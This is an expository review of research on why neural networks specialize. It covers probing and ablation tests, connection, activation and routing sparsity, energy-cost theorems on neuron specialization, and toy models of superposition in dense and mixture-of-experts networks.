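# Sparse connections and sparse activity as causes of specialization in neural networks

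## What it means for a unit to specialize, and the kinds of sparsity

A neural network is a program made of many simple computing elements, called neurons, and weighted connections that carry signals between them. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task. Specialization means that separate parts of the trained network do separate jobs. One explanation for it, which comes partly from the study of brains, is that a network with few connections, or with few neurons active at a time, may have to divide its work in ways that a network with more of them would not need to.

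A network with two halves can be trained to identify two handwritten digits and give an answer that depends on both. Each half is a group of densely connected neurons with some connections to the other half. The left half could identify the first digit while the right half identifies the second. Each half could also identify both digits, or identify both poorly, with a final layer combining the two halves' predictions. These networks might all give the same answers, so we can't tell from the answers alone which one training has produced. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks of this type to find out when each half specializes in one digit.

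A unit is any part of a network whose function someone wants to know: a neuron, a module, or an expert (one of many parallel subnetworks inside a layer). A module is a group of neurons that researchers treat as one part, whether it was built in or found afterwards. The two halves are modules. Functional specialization is the degree to which a unit serves one subtask or variable and not the others. Structural modularity is the degree to which connections lie within modules rather than between them, and researchers often measure it by a number called Q. Some papers, including *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), instead use "modular" to mean very pronounced functional specialization.

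Modular wiring doesn't guarantee specialized modules. Suppose a network's two halves have no connections between them, but each half sees both digits and the final layer adds up their outputs. The wiring is as modular as two groups allow, yet each half can still learn both digits. Modules can also specialize without modular wiring. In a network with every possible connection, training can push the weights between the halves very close to zero, so that each half handles its own digit. Counting connections would not reveal these modules.

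### Three tests of specialization

Probing tests what information a unit carries. The researcher freezes the trained network and trains a small separate classifier to predict some variable, such as the first digit, from the activity of one unit. Suppose the classifier gets the first digit right 95% of the time from the left half and the second digit only 12% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. Rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1, those scores are 0.94 and 0.02. The gap of 0.92 shows that the left half carries information about the first digit and almost none about the second.

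Ablation tests whether a network depends on a unit by switching the unit off and measuring how the network's performance changes. Researchers set the unit's activity either to zero or to its average over many inputs. Using the average avoids giving later layers values far from those that occurred in training. One ablation is weak evidence of specialization. If ablating the left half of a network that reads two digits hurts only its reading of the first, that digit may just have been harder to read, so that any damage would have hurt it. A double dissociation is stronger evidence: ablating the left half impairs reading of the first digit but not the second, and ablating the right half does the opposite. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, describe this as the gold standard in neuroscience, though Béna and Goodman warn that even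 double dissociations can mislead when they rest on single lesions.

The remaining test is to identify which inputs drive the unit. One can record a neuron's responses to thousands of images and see which classes excite it. Neuroscientists call this preference for some inputs over others selectivity. In a network that takes two digits as input, one can hold the first digit fixed, vary the second, and measure how much a module's activity changes. For an expert, the usual shortcut is to count how many inputs of each kind it receives.

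Béna and Goodman connect each test to a definition of a module that goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A module should carry out only part of a larger function (probing), damage to it should leave other modules working (ablation), and it should respond only to certain types of input (selectivity).

### Why the tests can disagree

A unit can hold information that later parts of the network don't use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count objects, then transplanted activity from its run on one image into its run on another. In the last layers, a probe could read the count from the patches that contained objects, but transplanting those patches did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, transplanting the same patches shifted the answer, even though the probe did poorly on them. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues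 (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar mismatch in a language model. Most of the features that a truth-detecting probe weighted heavily were not among those to which the model's True or False answer was most sensitive.

The inputs that excite a unit can also be a poor guide to what it does. Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, describe an expert in an image network that seemed to specialize in deer. On a broader set of pictures, it preferred grainy texture, which the deer photographs shared. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, point out that an expert can receive an input and still do little with it, because its output may be close to zero. For this reason, *What Gets Activated* (2026) distinguishes between a "domain expert", which receives a large share of the inputs from some field, and a "driver expert", which changes performance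 in that field when it is disturbed.

Ablation has its own limitations. If two units do the same job, removing either one may not affect performance. Sometimes other units partly take over the function of the ablated unit, which is called self-repair, and the measured drop in performance then understates what the unit normally contributed. The result also depends on how performance is measured, which is the central point of *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). Suppose a network classifies images spread evenly across 1,000 classes, and one class depends completely on a single unit. Ablating that unit can destroy accuracy on that class while lowering overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

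Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, add that ablation has a limit no better measure can remove, because the network was trained with the unit present. Ablation shows what that network loses without the unit, but not whether a network needs such a unit at all. Answering that question requires training another network under a rule that discourages selective neurons, since it might find a different solution and perform just as well.

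A researcher may also be testing the wrong units. Let neuron A have activity *x* + *y* and neuron B have activity *x* − *y*, where *x* carries the first digit and *y* the second. Ablating either neuron harms both digits, so by every test neither neuron specializes. But the two activities sum to 2*x* and differ by 2*y*, so removing the sum and leaving the difference wipes out the first digit and spares the second. Saha and colleagues search systematically for such combinations and ablate them instead of single neurons. A finding of no specialization therefore applies only to the units tested.

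A specialization score from any of these methods means little without the score of an untrained network of the same shape as a baseline. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probing, and even causal analysis, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

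### Kinds of sparsity

Connection sparsity means that only a small fraction of the possible connections between two modules exist. With 25 neurons in each half of the digit network, 625 connections could run from left to right and 625 from right to left. Keeping six in each direction leaves about 1% of them.

Weight sparsity means that only a small fraction of all the network's weights are nonzero, wherever they lie. For example, a network with a thousand nonzero weights out of a million has 0.1% nonzero. The digit network just described is not sparse in this sense, because each half still has all 625 of its internal connections, so 1,262 of the 2,500 possible weights remain, about half.

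Under activation sparsity, only a small fraction of neurons is active on any one input, and the active neurons differ between inputs, but every weight may be nonzero. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues imposed this on an already trained language model by zeroing all but the strongest activations (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026). They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, or 7.8%, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026).

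Routing sparsity occurs in mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many experts and a small network called a router. Text reaches a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token arrives at the layer as a list of numbers. The router uses that list to compute a score for every expert. Only the few experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs using weights derived from the scores, such as 0.7 times one output plus 0.3 times another. Designers usually add load balancing, which is any training method that makes the router use all experts about equally. Herbst and colleagues define routing sparsity as the number of experts used per token divided by the number available. Two out of eight gives 0.25 and eight out of 128 gives about 0.06, so a smaller number means sparser routing.

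The other constraints set limits, while an energy penalty only discourages large activations or weights. Training reduces a number called the loss, which normally measures error, and the penalty adds a term that grows with the size of the activations or weights. If that term is 0.01 times the sum of the squared activations, two neurons with activations 3 and 4 add 0.01 × (9 + 16) = 0.25 to the loss. One neuron at 5 with the other silent adds the same amount. If the term uses absolute values instead of squares, the first arrangement adds 0.07 and the second adds 0.05. Whether a penalty on activity favours concentrating it in fewer neurons can therefore depend on the penalty's formula.

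### Division of labour, or sharing

The digit network shows how scarcity could cause specialization. If each half has just enough neurons to read one digit, neither can read both, so the halves have to split the task. With ten times as many neurons, each half can read both digits, and the duplication can persist because training doesn't penalize it. Béna and Goodman say that abundant resources leave no incentive to share or reuse them. A shortage of connections instead limits the information that passes between the halves. Each half receives only its own digit directly and can learn little about the other through a few connections, so it works mainly on its own digit. Tangtartharakul and Storrs apply the same reasoning about scarcity when they shrink each expert as the number of experts grows, expecting small experts to take on complementary roles.

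The rival intuition is that a shortage of neurons makes neurons polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, where a monosemantic neuron responds to one. A network with ten neurons and a hundred features (properties of the input that the network represents) can't give each feature its own neuron. It can let features overlap, which does little harm if the overlapping features rarely occur together. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, where a layer of ten neurons has ten dimensions. A commonly cited example of a polysemantic neuron is one in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *RouterInterp* (2026) extends the idea to whole experts, any one of which may serve many unrelated kinds of input.

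A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. The neurons with activities *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* each respond to two features, but there are also two dimensions, so the features don't outnumber the dimensions. Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can also depend on whether we look at its inputs or its output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a language model neuron that fires for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics are unrelated, but the neuron's output adds the name John in both cases.

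In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes the idea that neurons in a network short of room come to share unrelated concepts. Cammarata argues that the neurons instead combine related concepts into coarser ones, so that one neuron stands for cars in general where a larger network would have several for particular kinds of car.

The effect of sparsity depends on whether a network has few neurons in total or few active at once. When jobs outnumber neurons, some jobs must share neurons. But a layer that uses 320 neurons at a time may still have 4,096 in total, so it can reserve some for jobs that rarely arise. It also matters whether the jobs arise together. Every input to the digit network contains two digits, so a neuron that confuses them does damage every time. A neuron that confuses cat faces with car fronts does less harm, because the two seldom appear in the same photograph.

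### Why specialization is wanted, and what could show its cause

Specialized parts are of practical interest because people can understand, remove or run them alone. If an expert has one job, a researcher can study it in isolation. If knowledge of a dangerous subject sits in one module, a developer could delete that module. By contrast, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it. A user who needs only one skill could load only the part that has it. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* lists two more benefits, reuse across related tasks and protection against catastrophic forgetting, which is the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones.

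Observations of released models can establish that specialized units exist in networks people use, but they are weak evidence about what causes the specialization. A sparse model and a dense one usually differ in training data and training recipe as well as in sparsity, and matching them on size, as Herbst and colleagues do, removes only some of the differences. Ablations of a finished model show which units it depends on, but not how it came to depend on them.

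A controlled experiment can supply that history, because the researcher trains several networks that differ in one respect. Changing only one thing is difficult, however. Tangtartharakul and Storrs compare networks with 4, 8 and 16 experts and hold the total number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) near 46 million, which rules out total size as an explanation. But the networks with more experts have smaller experts, and their routing is also sparser, because two experts process each image in every network. A difference between these networks could therefore come from the number of experts, their size or the sparsity of the routing. Even when only one thing changes, the result applies only to networks and tasks like those in the experiment.

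A proof avoids both problems within its assumptions. It can show that, under a given energy penalty, every best solution has specialized neurons for any data that meet the stated conditions. But the assumptions usually describe something far simpler than a working network, and a theorem about the best solution doesn't establish whether training ever reaches it.

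## Proofs about when an energy cost makes neurons specialize

Two neurons with activities *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* carry the same information as two neurons with activities *x* and *y*, so training for accuracy alone does not favor the specialized pair. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved that an energy cost can favor it, provided that neurons also cannot have negative activity. Both conditions come from biology, since a brain cell cannot fire fewer than zero times a second and firing uses energy. The close equivalents in artificial networks are the common activation function ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero, and an energy penalty that increases with activity.

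### Why a mixed neuron costs more

The theorem concerns task factors, quantities that vary independently of one another, such as the position and colour of an object. Each factor averages zero, ranges from −*a* to *a* and has variance *σ*². A neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the factors plus a constant baseline, which must be large enough that the activity never falls below zero. The energy of a code is each neuron's average squared activity, summed over all neurons. The theorem also fixes the total variance of the neurons, because otherwise the energy would be lowest when every neuron was silent.

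A neuron's average squared activity equals its variance plus the square of its mean. The factors average zero, so the neuron's mean activity is its baseline. Since the total variance is the same for every code, one code can use less energy than another only if its baselines are smaller.

A neuron that responds to 0.8*e*₁ − 0.6*e*₂, where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are two factors, has its lowest value, −1.4*a*, when *e*₁ = −*a* and *e*₂ = *a*. It therefore needs a baseline of 1.4*a*, which adds 1.96*a*² to the energy. If each factor instead has its own neuron, with weights 0.8 and 0.6, the baselines are 0.8*a* and 0.6*a*, which add 0.64*a*² + 0.36*a*² = *a*². The variance adds *σ*² in both cases. If the factors are uniformly distributed, *σ*² is *a*²/3, so the total energy is about 2.29*a*² for the mixed neuron and 1.33*a*² for the two specialized neurons.

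This comparison is between one neuron and two, but the result is the same when both sides have two neurons. The mixed neurons 0.8*e*₁ − 0.6*e*₂ and 0.6*e*₁ + 0.8*e*₂ together preserve all the information about both factors. Each needs a baseline of 1.4*a*, so their baselines add 2 × (1.4*a*)² = 3.92*a*² to the energy. Two neurons that follow *e*₁ and *e*₂ directly have the same total variance, but their baselines add only 2*a*².

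In general, a neuron with weights *m*₁ and *m*₂ needs a baseline of *a*(|*m*₁| + |*m*₂|). Squaring this gives *a*²(*m*₁² + *m*₂² + 2|*m*₁||*m*₂|). Fixing the total variance also fixes the sum of the squared weights over all neurons, so only the product term can be reduced. It is zero exactly when every neuron has at most one nonzero weight, so every code that uses the least energy is specialized. If activity could be negative, all the baselines could be zero and the mixed and specialized pairs would use the same energy.

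### Keeping every factor, and a correction

This first theorem rules out mixed neurons, but it doesn't guarantee a useful code. A network could put all its variance into one neuron that follows one factor, leave out the other factors, and still reach the minimum energy.

The second theorem of Whittington and colleagues closes this gap by requiring a linear readout to reproduce data from the neurons' activity without error. The data are a linear mixture of *k* factors. Each factor must enter the mixture at right angles to the others and with the same strength *d*. The theorem also fixes *K*, the sum of the squared readout weights. Otherwise, halving every activity and doubling every readout weight would always cut the energy to a quarter with no loss of accuracy, so no code would have the lowest energy.

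Under these conditions the energy is at least (*σ*² + *a*²)*k*²*d*²/*K*, plus the product terms from mixed neurons. A specialized code has no product terms and reaches this bound, so any code with mixed neurons uses more energy. Since the readout must recover all the data, each factor gets at least one neuron. The theorem therefore requires at least as many neurons as factors, so it doesn't cover superposition.

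The version published in 2023 did not require the neurons to be linear functions of the factors, and its proof discarded a part of the neurons' activity that does not affect the readout. Jacob Zavatone-Veth found the error, and Whittington and colleagues published a correction with a counterexample in October 2026.

Let the factors *e*₁ and *e*₂ be uniform between −1 and 1, and define *u* = (*e*₁ + *e*₂)/√2 and *v* = (*e*₁ − *e*₂)/√2. One neuron has activity *u* when *u* is positive and is silent otherwise. A second has activity −*u* when *u* is negative and is silent otherwise. Two more neurons encode *v* in the same way. The readout recovers *u* exactly by subtracting the second neuron's activity from the first's, and no neuron needs a baseline. The energy is the average of *u*² + *v*², which is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with the same *K*. All four neurons in this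 lower-energy code still respond to both factors.

In the counterexample, the mixed code only ties with a specialized one. Splitting *e*₁ and *e*₂ themselves into positive and negative parts also has an energy cost of 2/3, because *u*² + *v*² equals *e*₁² + *e*₂². Whittington and colleagues prove that no code without negative activity can have a lower energy cost at that *K*. When activity can be a nonlinear function of the factors, an energy cost may therefore favour neither code.

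This kind of splitting also occurs in the retina, which has pairs of neurons, called ON and OFF, that respond to opposite changes in the same variable. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) proved in *Convex Efficient Coding* that the lowest-energy nonlinear code for a single variable uses such pairs unless the variable is zero often enough.

The counterexample is possible because it has spare neurons, using four for two factors. Zhou and Klindt (2026) proved in *Complete or Sparse* a similar theorem that does allow nonlinear networks, but only with exactly as many neurons as factors. Their network classifies its inputs, and the factors are nonnegative quantities whose distributions depend on the class. With no spare neurons, the most accurate classifier has to represent the factors linearly. Among linear representations with a fixed variance within classes, the one that uses the least energy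 gives each neuron one factor. Extra neurons allow activity that can take any form without affecting the network's answer.

In simulations, ReLU networks slowly reached the specialized code, while otherwise identical networks whose activity could be negative stayed mixed. However, the theorem is sensitive to its assumptions about the data. Specialization became much weaker when Zhou and Klindt let the factors take negative values. Designers would also rarely know the number of factors in real data, so they usually could not match the number of neurons to it.

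### Why sparsity is a different constraint

Whittington and colleagues tested their theory by training linear networks on inputs in which a random rotation had mixed six independent factors. The hidden layer had 188 neurons, far more than the task required. Training discouraged negative activity, large activity and large weights. With all three constraints, the neurons specialized, and removing any one constraint made the neurons mix factors again.

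ReLU also makes many neurons silent, so Whittington and colleagues tested whether sparsity causes the specialization. They trained networks with a sparsity penalty on the sum of absolute activities, but the neurons did not specialize at any strength they tried. A sparsity penalty on the weights did not produce specialization either.

For example, suppose two factors are uniform between −1 and 1, and activity can be negative as well as positive. Neurons that follow *e*₁ and *e*₂ have an average absolute activity of 0.5 each, or 1 in total. The mixed neurons *u* and *v* average about 0.471 each, or 0.943 in total. The penalty is lower for the mixed pair, so it pushes training away from specialization. Geometrically, the points with equal penalty form a diamond, and a square cloud of data fits best inside a diamond when it is turned by 45 degrees.

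Forbidding negative activity removes this preference for mixing but doesn't reverse it. The neuron 0.8*e*₁ − 0.6*e*₂ needs a baseline of 1.4*a*, and the two specialized neurons need the same total, 0.8*a* + 0.6*a*. A penalty on absolute activity is therefore the same for both, and the specialized neurons have a lower penalty only when the penalty grows faster than activity does. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) proved that specialized neurons have the lower penalty when it is any power of activity above one, as long as every combination of extreme values can occur. For absolute activity they could guarantee only a tie.

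Sparsity penalties can separate categories, though. Whittington and colleagues trained a network on six categories, only one of which was present at a time. Both their own constraints and a sparsity penalty gave the categories separate neurons. A code with one neuron per category is very sparse because only one neuron is active on each input. Independent factors, by contrast, all have some value on every input.

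A network can have specialized neurons without sparse activity, or the reverse, which matters for any claim that activation sparsity causes specialization. In the linear theorem, a specialized neuron with activity *e*₁ + *a* is silent only when *e*₁ is at its minimum, so in the best code almost every neuron in use is active on almost every input. In the nonlinear counterexample, all the neurons are mixed even though half of them are silent on any input.

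When neurons specialize in a network where few are active, the cause could be the limit on how many are active, the ban on negative activity, a penalty on squared activity, or data in which only one category appears at a time. Studies of activity penalties in larger networks also have to separate these explanations.

### How the data decide

The mixed neuron in the first example needs a baseline of 1.4*a* only because some input combines *e*₁ = −*a* with *e*₂ = *a*. Such combinations can always occur when the factors are independent. Suppose instead that the data fill a diamond with corners at −*a* and *a* on each axis, so that whenever one factor is extreme the other is near zero. The lowest value of 0.8*e*₁ − 0.6*e*₂ is then −0.8*a*, so the neuron's baseline uses 0.64*a*² of energy. The two specialized neurons still use *a*² each, because each factor still reaches −*a*. Mixing now uses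 less energy, even though the factors remain uncorrelated.

Dorrell and colleagues turned this reasoning into an exact condition for any finite dataset. They studied a linear autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input from the activity of its hidden neurons. The input consists of the factors themselves, which the network must reconstruct perfectly. It has more hidden neurons than factors, and neural activity cannot be negative. The network minimizes its average squared activity plus *λ* times the sum of its squared weights, so *λ* sets the strength of the weight penalty.

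Shift each factor so that it averages zero, and flip its sign if necessary so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. For two factors, the best code is specialized if and only if every mixture with nonzero weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ satisfies

(min[*w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂])² + 2*w*₁*w*₂ cov(*e*₁, *e*₂) > (*w*₁ min *e*₁)² + (*w*₂ min *e*₂)²

Each minimum is over the dataset, and cov is the covariance, which measures how the two factors vary together. The first term is the baseline cost of a mixed neuron, and the right-hand side is the baseline cost of two specialized ones. The covariance term accounts for the change in variance when the factors share a neuron. If even one choice of weights violates the inequality, the best code contains some mixing.

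The condition also has a geometric form. For two uncorrelated factors that range from −*a* to *a*, the best code is specialized if a rubber band stretched around the data points would enclose the circle of radius *a* centered at the origin. This holds when the data form a square, but not when they form the diamond. If the factors are correlated, the circle becomes an ellipse.

Dorrell and colleagues compared two datasets that differed by a single point at the edge of the data. With the point included, the band enclosed the ellipse, and every neuron in the best code followed one factor. Removing the point made the band cut into the ellipse, and mixed neurons appeared. Across many other datasets, the condition correctly predicted which codes would be specialized, while a standard measure of statistical dependence between the factors did not.

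The condition does not depend on *λ*, the strength of the weight penalty. If the strength with which the code represents each factor is held fixed, the weight cost is lowest when different factors occupy perpendicular directions in the space of neural activity, as they always do in specialized codes. When the data satisfy the inequality, the activity cost also favours specialization, so the two costs never conflict.

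If the data violate this condition, transferring a tiny part of the best specialized code's activity to a new mixed neuron reduces the activity cost. The weight cost barely rises, because the specialized code minimizes it and small steps away from a minimum have little effect. For a small enough transfer, the activity cost falls by more than the weight cost rises, whatever the value of *λ*.

So in this setting, as long as there is some weight penalty, its strength doesn't affect whether neurons specialize or mix. That depends on whether the data meet the condition. This counts against the idea that enough scarcity always forces a division of labour, at least when the scarce resource is energy.

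The result depends partly on the factors entering the network at right angles. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues derived the exact condition for specialization when factors enter along overlapping directions, and *λ* reappears in that condition. The weight penalty then favours similar representations for factors with similar directions. This can cause mixing in data that would otherwise give a specialized code, though in some cases it has the opposite effect.

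The other is perfect reconstruction. Dorrell and colleagues trained networks on four points at the corners of a square, with one corner appearing only 1% of the time. When errors were penalized heavily enough, the network reproduced all four corners and specialized. When errors were penalized less, it got the rare corner wrong and used a mixed code that saved energy. Most networks make some errors, so the size of the energy penalty relative to the error penalty can affect whether they specialize.

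### How far nonlinear networks agree

A proof about which code uses the least energy doesn't show that training will find it. *Convex Efficient Coding* partly addresses this question. Dorrell and colleagues describe a code by how similar its responses are to each pair of inputs. They show that, under this description, a large family of problems, including some with ReLU networks, has no local optimum worse than the global one if neurons outnumber data points. The guarantee doesn't extend to ordinary training, which adjusts weights directly.

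Simulations of nonlinear networks partly match the linear theory. Whittington and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on nonlinear mixtures of six factors. Neurons in the early layers were mixed, and those in layers closer to the output were more specialized. In networks that compressed and rebuilt images, a stronger weight penalty produced more specialized neurons. The exact linear condition does not depend on the penalty's strength, but these networks were nonlinear and did not have to reproduce the images perfectly.

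Dorrell and colleagues tested how the data affects specialization, using small images in which a single pixel was lit. Each image was divided into nine regions of nine pixels, and a ReLU network had to report which region contained the lit pixel and where in that region it was. With energy penalties on activity and weights, separate groups of neurons handled the two answers. Networks without the constraints had neurons that handled both.

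The researchers then removed combinations of region and position from the training data. Removing several from one corner of the table of combinations made neurons mix the two variables, while removing many along the diagonals did not. This matches the linear theory's emphasis on extreme combinations, but the boundary was less sharp. Deleting a single corner combination did not cause mixing, whereas deleting a single point had done so in the linear example.

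The same trend appeared in a nonlinear autoencoder with three factors and in recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves over time. Recurrent networks trained to produce two waves usually used separate neurons for each. The waves shared neurons when one frequency was a whole multiple of the other, because some extreme combinations of the two waves then never occur.

None of these theorems explains why the nonlinear networks specialized when they did. The image network had 25 hidden neurons for two factors, enough for the split, mixed code in Whittington and colleagues' counterexample, whose energy cost is no higher than that of a specialized code. Something else in the task or the training may have favoured specialization, but the simulations do not show what.

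## Toy models of neurons that must share many features

The energy-cost theorems don't cover networks with fewer neurons than features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied that case in networks small enough to inspect completely. They found that having too few neurons made features overlap, provided that each feature was rare in the data.

### How overlap reduces error

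The network compresses a list of *n* numbers, each standing for one feature, into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to reconstruct the original list. Each feature is zero with probability *S* and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The compressed version of an input *x* is *h* = *Wx*, where *W* is a table of weights, and the reconstruction is ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*), where *b* holds one adjustable constant per feature. Each column of *W* is the direction in which the network stores one feature. The loss multiplies the squared error on each feature by that feature's importance, a number the researchers choose.

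*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, with one dimension and two features that each equal 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The network could store the first feature and always output 0 for the second, which gives an expected squared error of *p*. It could instead store the difference, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. Applying ReLU to *h* then recovers the first feature, and applying it to −*h* recovers the second. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and the network outputs 0 for each. The expected error is therefore 2*p*², which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.1, overlapping the features gives an error of 0.02, while dropping one gives an error of 0.1.

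The ReLU is essential here. The best linear readout of *h* explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves how large the advantage of overlap can be in a nearly identical network that replaces ReLU with an odd power, such as a cube. Cubing suppresses small amounts of interference, since 0.1 becomes 0.001. When there are more than *m*³ features and each appears less than about once in *m*³ inputs, the best overlapping code reduces the loss by an amount proportional to *pm*³, compared with only *pm* without overlap.

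### Ignoring, overlapping or separating a feature

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the rest. At a sparsity of *S* = 0.8, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at *S* = 0.9 it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

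To see where these changes happen, the researchers returned to the case of two features and one dimension. They varied how rare both features were and made the second between a tenth and ten times as important as the first. Depending on these settings, the network ignored the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or used the dimension for both. The switches between these outcomes were abrupt because each arrangement has its own loss curve, and the best weights jump between arrangements where two curves cross, much as water changes phase at a particular temperature.

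That calculation compared only a few natural arrangements. Shi and colleagues describe another, which Tom McGrath found through an exact calculation for a version without *b*. When both features are important and common, the network can store them in the same direction with the same sign, which makes them indistinguishable.

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) analysed a related quadratic model in which features may receive fractions of a dimension. According to Shi and colleagues, a feature of intermediate importance receives a fraction if the average of its fourth power is more than three times the square of its average squared value. A feature that equals 1 or −1 equally often, and is otherwise 0, passes this threshold if it is nonzero on fewer than a third of inputs. Below the threshold, each feature gets a whole dimension or none.

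The results so far concern directions rather than individual neurons, because the compressed layer in the original model has no activation function and rotating all its directions together leaves the network's output unchanged. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to that layer and trained the model on ten features with five neurons. Every neuron represented a single feature when each feature was present at least half the time, but several features when each was present only 5% to 8% of the time. Networks that had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons showed the same trend, so features shared neurons during computation as well as storage.

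Some evidence suggests that language models also store features in superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that the overlap between vectors in their output layers shrinks in proportion to 1/√*m*, as the toy model predicts under superposition. Random directions overlap by about the same amount, though, so this result doesn't identify which features a model stores.

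### Rare features and sparse activity

Sparse features in the data encourage superposition, while enforcing sparse activity inside the network can discourage it. Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy models by penalizing the sum of absolute activities in the compressed layer, but the loss rose, partly because the penalty eliminated less important features.

A similar penalty separated Whittington and colleagues' categories but not their independent factors. Rare features are closer to the categories.

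Elhage and colleagues also predicted that mixture-of-experts models should have less superposition. If every neuron runs on every input, giving a rare feature its own neuron wastes computation most of the time. If only active neurons needed computation, one could split a polysemantic neuron into one neuron per feature with almost no extra computation. Routing to experts moves a network partway towards that situation.

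### The same model divided among experts

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this prediction by giving each expert its own copy of the toy model, with separate weights. A router picks *k* experts for each input, and the network sums their reconstructions, weighted by the router.

In a single network, the number of features per dimension is roughly the sum of all squared weights divided by *m*, because each fully stored feature contributes about 1 to the sum. For experts with *m* dimensions each, Chaudhari and colleagues use

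features per dimension = (1/*k*) Σₑ *p*ₑ ‖*W*ᵉ‖² / *m*

where ‖*W*ᵉ‖² is the sum of expert *e*'s squared weights and *p*ₑ measures how much the router uses that expert. A value above 1 indicates superposition.

Every network received 100 equally important features and had 20 dimensions in total. The dense network kept its dimensions together, while the mixture-of-experts networks divided them among 4 experts with five dimensions each, 10 with two, or 20 with one, and ran 1, 2 or 5 experts per input. The dense network stored the most features per dimension, and the number fell as the number of experts grew. The mixture-of-experts networks tended to stay near one feature per dimension.

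The comparison between the dense network and the four experts supports the prediction, but the trend from 4 to 20 experts is harder to interpret. Chaudhari and colleagues describe *p*ₑ both as the probability that an expert runs and as its average router weight. The probabilities sum to *k*, while the weights sum to 1. If they used the weights, the formula divides by an extra factor of *k*, so the result would fall as *k* rose from 1 to 5 even if every expert stored features the same way. The experts also became smaller. An expert with one dimension can keep at most two features apart, one on each side of zero, which limits useful overlap regardless of the routing.

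The mixture-of-experts networks had less overlap than the dense network, but their reconstruction loss was higher at every level of feature sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, though the gap shrank as experts were added. Some gap is expected because they used only four or five dimensions per input, while the dense network used 20. Still, this result doesn't support the suggestion in the paper's abstract that such networks might become more interpretable "without sacrificing performance".

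Chaudhari and colleagues also looked for the abrupt switches that Elhage and colleagues had found. They used two or three features and activated one expert per input, with each expert the same size as the dense network. The dense networks switched abruptly, but the boundaries between solutions blurred with several experts. When features were absent roughly 48% to 70% of the time, there was no clear pattern across neighbouring settings in whether some experts ignored, overlapped or separated a feature. Chaudhari and colleagues infer that these solutions have similar losses. Training was less stable with more experts, so some of the blurring may come from runs that ended in different solutions rather than from a gradual change in the best one.

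Chaudhari and colleagues call a network "more monosemantic" when its features overlap less. This is a weaker property than having one concept per neuron, since neurons that compute *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* are polysemantic even though their features don't overlap. The experts in this toy model also have no activation function in their compressed layer, so nothing favors aligning features with individual neurons. The results are therefore evidence about superposition within experts, but not about whether their neurons specialize.

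### How the router's starting point matters

An expert could also specialize in particular features. To study this, Chaudhari and colleagues set the router's initial weights so that each expert began with chosen features. They used 20 features and four experts with five dimensions each. When each expert began with a single feature, it ended up storing that feature alone, without overlap.

When each expert began with five features, the outcome was less even. If the first expert began with the five most important features, it stored four of them without overlap, while the other experts stored none of theirs that way. If the researchers spread the important features randomly across the experts, each expert stored only the most important of its starting features without overlap.

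They then trained 200 larger networks with ten experts each, 100 with assigned starting features and 100 with ordinary random starting weights. About 67% of experts with assigned features stored at least one feature without overlap, compared with 54% of the others. Among experts with exactly one such feature, those with assigned features received every input that contained only that feature, while those with random starting weights received 67% of such inputs.

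Differences in importance between features also mattered. When all features were equally important, the experts overlapped all of them, although each expert overlapped the features it began with somewhat less than the others. Sparse routing thus allowed several divisions of labour, and the starting weights and the data influenced which one training reached.

### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

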